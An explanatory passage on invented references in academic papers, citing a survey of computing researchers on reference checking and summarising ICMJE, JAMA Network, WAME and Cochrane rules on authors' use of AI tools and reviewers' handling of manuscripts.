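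Reviewers can't be relied on to catch invented references that authors miss. Xu and colleagues received 94 usable responses to a survey of computing researchers. In it, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference records without checking them.

### What journals and professional bodies require

ICMJE (2025) updated its guidance on authors' responsibility for accurate references, and ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI the following January. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* requires people to ensure that AI-assisted content is accurate and cites appropriate sources. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should disclose in both the cover letter and the paper how they used AI, and may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source. Failing to disclose AI use can count as misconduct in some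 circumstances.

The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and related journals, went further in August 2026. It prohibits authors from using AI to generate references, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) adds that authors are responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit, whether a person or an AI tool produced it.

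The World Association of Medical Editors issued recommendations on chatbots in 2023, and Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, has a policy on AI-generated content. According to the University of Texas Libraries guide to such policies, they generally bar authors from listing an AI tool as an author and require them to check its output and report how they used it.

These rules apply to people who write papers but not to doctors who ask a chatbot about a patient. They also limit how reviewers can check references. ICMJE tells editors and reviewers not to upload a submitted manuscript to an AI system that can't assure confidentiality, unless the authors explicitly permit it. A reviewer who suspects an invented reference can still search for its title in PubMed.
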